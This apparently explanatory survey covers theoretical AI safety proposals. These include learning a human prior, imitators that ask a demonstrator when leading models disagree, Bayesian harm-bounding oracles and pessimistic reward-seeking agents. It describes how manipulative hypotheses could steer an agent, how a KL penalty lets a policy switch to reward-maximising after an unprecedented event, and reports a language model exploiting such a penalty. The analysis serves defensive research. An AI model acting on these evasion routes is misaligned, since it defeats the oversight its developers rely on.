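In 2020 Christiano suggested treating the prior itself as the safety problem. On his account, planners inside a hypothesis predict better than the agent because they reason from a better prior, and they would lose this advantage if the agent started from an equally good one. People can't write down their own prior, so he proposed learning it from their judgments.

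A hypothesis in this scheme is a text $Z$ of background assumptions, such as forecasting models and estimates. A person rates how plausible $Z$ is. The person also predicts the answers $y$ to some past questions $x$ while taking $Z$ for granted, and a neural network $f$ learns to imitate those predictions. A search then looks for the text with the highest value of

$$\log_2 \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log_2 f(y \mid x, Z).$$

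Three invented texts show how people's disbelief enters the score.

| Text | Plausibility in bits | Probability given to each right answer | Score after 100 questions | Score after 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb | −10 | 0.6 | −84 | −747 |
| A statistical model | −30 | 0.8 | −62 | −352 |
| Beings in another universe write our data | −200 | 0.9 | −215 | −352 |

The last text starts far behind because people find it absurd, but it has caught up by 1,000 questions. Human judgment therefore works as a penalty. A manipulative text that predicts no better than the statistical model stays 170 bits behind forever, but one that predicts better eventually overtakes it. True theories that sound absurd, as quantum mechanics once did, can recover in the same way.

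A true hypothesis is excluded if it is too long for anyone to read or too difficult to use for prediction. Christiano hoped AI systems could debate what a whole library of assumptions implies, with people judging short extracts, but he expected such a library to be hard to find. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* adds that the network may be unable to learn people's judgments, even from plenty of examples.

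The network could also have aims of its own. Christiano guards against this by rewarding $f$ in training only for matching people, on questions drawn at random from the same pool as those it will answer later. This controls average quality, but not rare disasters. Suppose the network trains on 1,000 questions and then answers 10,000 more, and each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous. It has a 90 per cent chance of finishing training without a disaster, and then a 63 per cent chance of at least one in use. Christiano accepted this and left rare failures to other methods.

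### Beliefs in place of programs

The epistemic state prior, so far only a sketch, is for a chatbot that has to model its user. A prior over programs would include programs that contain planners, so each hypothesis is instead a set of probabilities the user might assign to statements about logic and the world. Under rules the designer chooses, statements start near a probability of one half, beliefs tend to stay stable and roughly consistent, and both their total information and their rate of change have a typical size in bits. The user can add claims, for example that they would repeat a text verbatim if asked.

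These rules exclude hypotheses that are not belief states and could penalise an accurate model of a user who acts from habit or changes their mind abruptly. The sketch may also fail to exclude programs. Making the beliefs consistent may require rules of inference, and its proposer suspects that a collection of such rules, weighted by simplicity, is a collection of programs in another form.

### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

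A designer who can't tell which hypotheses are manipulative can still notice when they disagree with the others. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, build an agent on this idea. It imitates a human demonstrator, so its hypotheses are models of that person, and each gives a probability to every action the person might take. The agent ranks the models by posterior weight, from $w_1$ downwards, and takes model $n$ seriously if

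$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + \dots + w_n),$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in this leading set gives it. These minima usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to choose. It updates its weights only on the demonstrator's choices.

In one example, an assistant can reply to a message, wait, or delete an archive. So far, the manipulative model's predictions have matched the true model's.

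| Model | Weight | Reply | Wait | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| True | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Crude | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the true model meets its threshold weight of 0.049, but the crude one falls short of its threshold of 0.05. The minima over the two leading models are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so the assistant asks with probability 98 per cent and never deletes the archive by itself. An ordinary Bayesian mixture would delete it with probability 59 per cent. If the demonstrator replies to the message, the true model's weight rises to 96 per cent and the other two models fall below their thresholds.

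The result depends heavily on $\alpha$. At 0.5, the true model would need a weight of 0.49 to stay in the leading set. It would drop out, and the assistant would delete the archive 98 per cent of the time without asking. At 0.01, the crude model joins the leading set, and the assistant needlessly asks half the time on routine messages where the other two models both assign 0.7 to replying and 0.3 to waiting.

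### What the true hypothesis needs

If the true model $\pi^d$ has prior weight $w(\pi^d)$, Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{the true model always stays in the leading set}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}.$$

The proof relies on the same fact about likelihood ratios as the lemma for BoMAI, that the true model is unlikely ever to lose most of its starting weight. If that weight is 0.38 in the example, a threshold of 0.05 keeps the true model with a probability of at least 87 per cent. Raising this to 99.9 per cent requires a threshold of 0.00038, which also keeps many more rival models. If the true model starts with less weight than $\alpha$, the theorem gives no guarantee. Cohen and colleagues regard the need to estimate this weight, and the need for the class to contain the true model, as the main weaknesses of their results.

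*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies a similar condition to a system that decides whether to allow another agent's action. Let $\delta$ be the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails. With a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, the true chance of harm never exceeds the largest value, over all theories, of

$$\frac{\text{posterior weight of the theory} \times \text{its predicted chance of harm}}{\delta \times \text{prior weight of the truth}}.$$

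If $\delta$ and the true theory's prior weight are both 0.01, this bound guarantees a risk below 1 per cent only when every theory that predicts harm with certainty has a posterior weight below one in a million. A system that relied on the bound would block the action until the evidence had pushed all such theories below that weight.

### How often the agent has to ask

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the imitator asks at step $t$, and let $|A|$ be the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

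$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Bigr] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)} + 12\Bigr).$$

Because the sum of $\theta_t^3$ over all steps is finite, $\theta_t$, the probability of asking at step $t$, approaches zero, but the agent may keep asking forever. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the expected number of questions in the first million steps would be about 2,000.

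In a toy experiment, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It had about half a million models of the demonstrator and a threshold of $10^{-14}$. About 12,300 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. The imitator queried the demonstrator 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. With these settings and equal prior weights, the theorem's limit on the number of queries is about $10^{50}$. The method can therefore do far better than its guarantee, at least when the true model belongs to a small, tidy class.

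The guarantee against disasters is similarly loose. Cohen and colleagues show that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, provided the true model remains in the leading set. An event the demonstrator would never cause keeps a probability of zero. But with the toy settings, the bound is informative about other events only if the demonstrator would cause them with a probability below about $10^{-10^{19}}$.

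Christiano gave an example in which many questions are unavoidable. There are $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and $N$ risky decisions. Each hypothesis predicts a catastrophe at a different decision, and only the true hypothesis is right. The agent can't tell which prediction is correct, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w(\pi^d)$, whereas the loss bound for a full mixture grows only with the logarithm of that quantity.

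Kosoy answered with a rule for two actions and hypotheses without randomness. Suppose the designer knows that the truth has a prior weight of at least $\delta$ and that all manipulative hypotheses together have at most $\varepsilon$. The agent discards hypotheses lighter than $\delta$ and acts when the supporters of one action outweigh those of the other by more than $\varepsilon$, or when nobody is left on the other side. Otherwise it asks. Removing every manipulative hypothesis could not reverse such a majority. At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Later, each eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the total is roughly

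$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, that is about 107 questions. Christiano agreed that this resolves the issue for predictable demonstrators and expected something like $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$ for random ones.

The dispute then moved to the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$. Christiano gives significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more. He argues that if models are a trillion bits long, a 100-bit difference between an honest model and a manipulative one would not be surprising. If the manipulative model is the shorter one, adding useless bits to it yields about $2^{100}$ manipulative variants that are still shorter than the truth. Cohen still thinks the honest model is probably shorter. He also points out that one question is enough to stop a single rival with $n$ times the truth's weight, and that rivals gain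 nothing individually by spreading their attempts out to exhaust the demonstrator. Christiano replies that if a billion competent rivals face an agent that can ask a billion questions, some will find a valuable moment when it probably won't ask. This reply seems right if there are that many rivals, but neither of them could establish that there are. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, have since rejected Christiano's 2016 argument as a reason to expect human extinction from systems trained to imitate people.

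Asking also causes delays that the count does not include, because the agent does nothing until someone answers. Christiano worries that many such systems might stop at the same moment.

### Why a penalty for unusual behaviour is not enough

A designer might try to avoid the questions by letting an agent pursue reward but penalising it for departing from an ordinary Bayesian imitator. Language model developers use this kind of penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail in any unprecedented situation.

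For each model of the demonstrator, the class contains another model that behaves identically until some event $E$ happens, then maximises reward. If the second model's description is 60 bits longer, its weight stays at $2^{-60}$ times the original's until $E$ occurs, however much data the imitator has seen. The agent can therefore wait for $E$ and switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy for a total penalty of about 60 bits, even if no human would act that way. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but their number falls extremely slowly.

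Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model under such a penalty and found that the model exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. The imitator that asks for help would avoid this problem in theory. If the true model is in the leading set and rules out an action, the minimum probability across the set is zero, so the penalty for taking that action is infinite. Nobody has tested this, because the exact imitator takes too much computation.

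### Planning for the worst case

The same agreement rule can govern an agent that seeks reward and may outperform its human mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that collects its most probable environments until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior weight. The agent then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set. It defers to the mentor if even this policy might earn nothing, or, with some randomness, if the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the limit, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

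Twins like those in Leike's dogmatic prior protect the agent here. For an event $E$ that has never happened, let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true environment $\mu$ that gives zero reward forever once $E$ occurs. As long as $\mu_E$ is in the set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or defers. Let $c_E$ be the ratio of the twin's prior weight to that of $\mu$. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

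$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The designer doesn't have to describe or even think of the event. But if $w(\mu)$ is 0.1 and the twin needs 20 extra bits, a failure probability of 1 per cent requires a set that covers all but about a billionth of the posterior weight. The rule also applies to good novelties as well as disasters, so the mentor has to do everything new before the agent does.

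A manipulative hypothesis in the set can make a good action look worthless, but it can't make any action look better than it is if the true hypothesis is also in the set. It can still steer the agent toward an action by making the alternatives look worse, until the mentor takes one of them and the outcome disproves the prediction.

This protection requires a class broad enough to contain the twin, and therefore programs that can detect the event. A designer who shrinks the class to save computation may remove the hypotheses that make the agent cautious. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a broad class, and they suggest looking for approximations.
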